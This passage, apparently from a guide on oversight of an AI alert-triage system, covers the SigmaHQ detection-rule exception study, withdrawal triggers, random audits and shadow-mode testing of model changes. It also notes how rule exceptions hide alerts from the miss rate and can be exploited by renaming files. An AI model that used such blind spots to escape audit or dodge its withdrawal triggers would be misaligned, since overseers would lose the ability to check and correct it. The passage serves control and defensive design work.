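Teams also reduce false alarms by adding exceptions to detection rules, so that a known harmless program no longer raises an alert. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced such exceptions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of security detection rules. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7 percent were still in place after three years. Exceptions lasted about as long when the rule was the only one in the collection covering a technique as when other rules also covered it.

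Each exception may be sensible. One rule detects the deletion of important scheduled tasks, and upgrades of Microsoft's Defender software kept setting it off. A maintainer stopped the false alarms by excluding actions by machine accounts, but recorded no condition for reconsidering the exception. Attackers can exploit some exceptions with little effort. Among those based on a file's location or name, 64.1 percent would apply to any program if an ordinary user gave its file a suitable name.

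The study covers a public rule collection, not the private rules of companies that use AI triage, and its automatic method sometimes misclassified changes. But those companies have the same incentives. When a triage system keeps escalating the same harmless activity, the easiest remedy is to add an exception to the detection rule or tell the model to ignore the activity. An exception in the rule is particularly hard to notice because the alert never reaches the triage system and so isn't counted in the miss rate.

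Every exception should have an owner, a reason and an expiry date. If nobody renews it by then, the alerts resume. The team should count suppressed events as dismissals and include them in the random audit.

### Withdrawing authority and repeating the test

The conditions for withdrawal belong in the same document as the conditions for approval, because a team that has come to depend on the system will find reasons to keep it running. These would suit the invented system:

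| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The random audit finds a confirmed miss | Send that group's dismissals to people until the team has found and fixed the cause |
| A miss comes to light in another way | Do the same, and search for similar closed alerts |
| The system dismisses more than 94% of a day's alerts | Pause dismissals and look for a silent log source or a changed model |
| People don't open uncertain or fallback alerts in time | Pause dismissals until they can keep up |
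| The team skips the audit for a month | Authority lapses until the audit resumes |

The 94 percent trigger needs no labels, so it can work within a day. The system normally dismisses about 89 percent of some 330 daily alerts, and random variation alone would almost never push the daily rate above 94 percent. The last trigger resembles NICE's condition that approval depends on continued evidence.

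Meta uses graded responses of this kind. It widens its audit when it suspects errors in the labels, freezes changes when quality has fallen for two or more rounds, and halts the process when the labels or categories themselves seem wrong.

The team can realistically withdraw the system's authority only if analysts can take over its work. Returning all 8,900 monthly dismissals to analysts would create almost 1,500 hours of work a month, enough for about nine full-time staff. Granting authority separately for each type of alert makes withdrawal easier, because the team can take back one type at a time.

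Changing the model, prompt or threshold creates an untested system. The current version should keep deciding while the new one runs on saved action-needed alerts that its developers haven't used. The new version has to meet the original limit on these alerts. With at least 299 of them on file, this takes hours instead of months. The team then repeats the fault-injection tests and runs both versions on live alerts in shadow mode, where people check every alert that only the new version would dismiss. If any of those alerts needed action, the current version would have caught it.

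Saved alerts can't show how the system will handle a new source, such as a different brand of intrusion sensor or messages from another clinic. People should handle alerts from that source until the system has completed a shadow run on those alerts, even if it keeps its authority over alerts from other sources.
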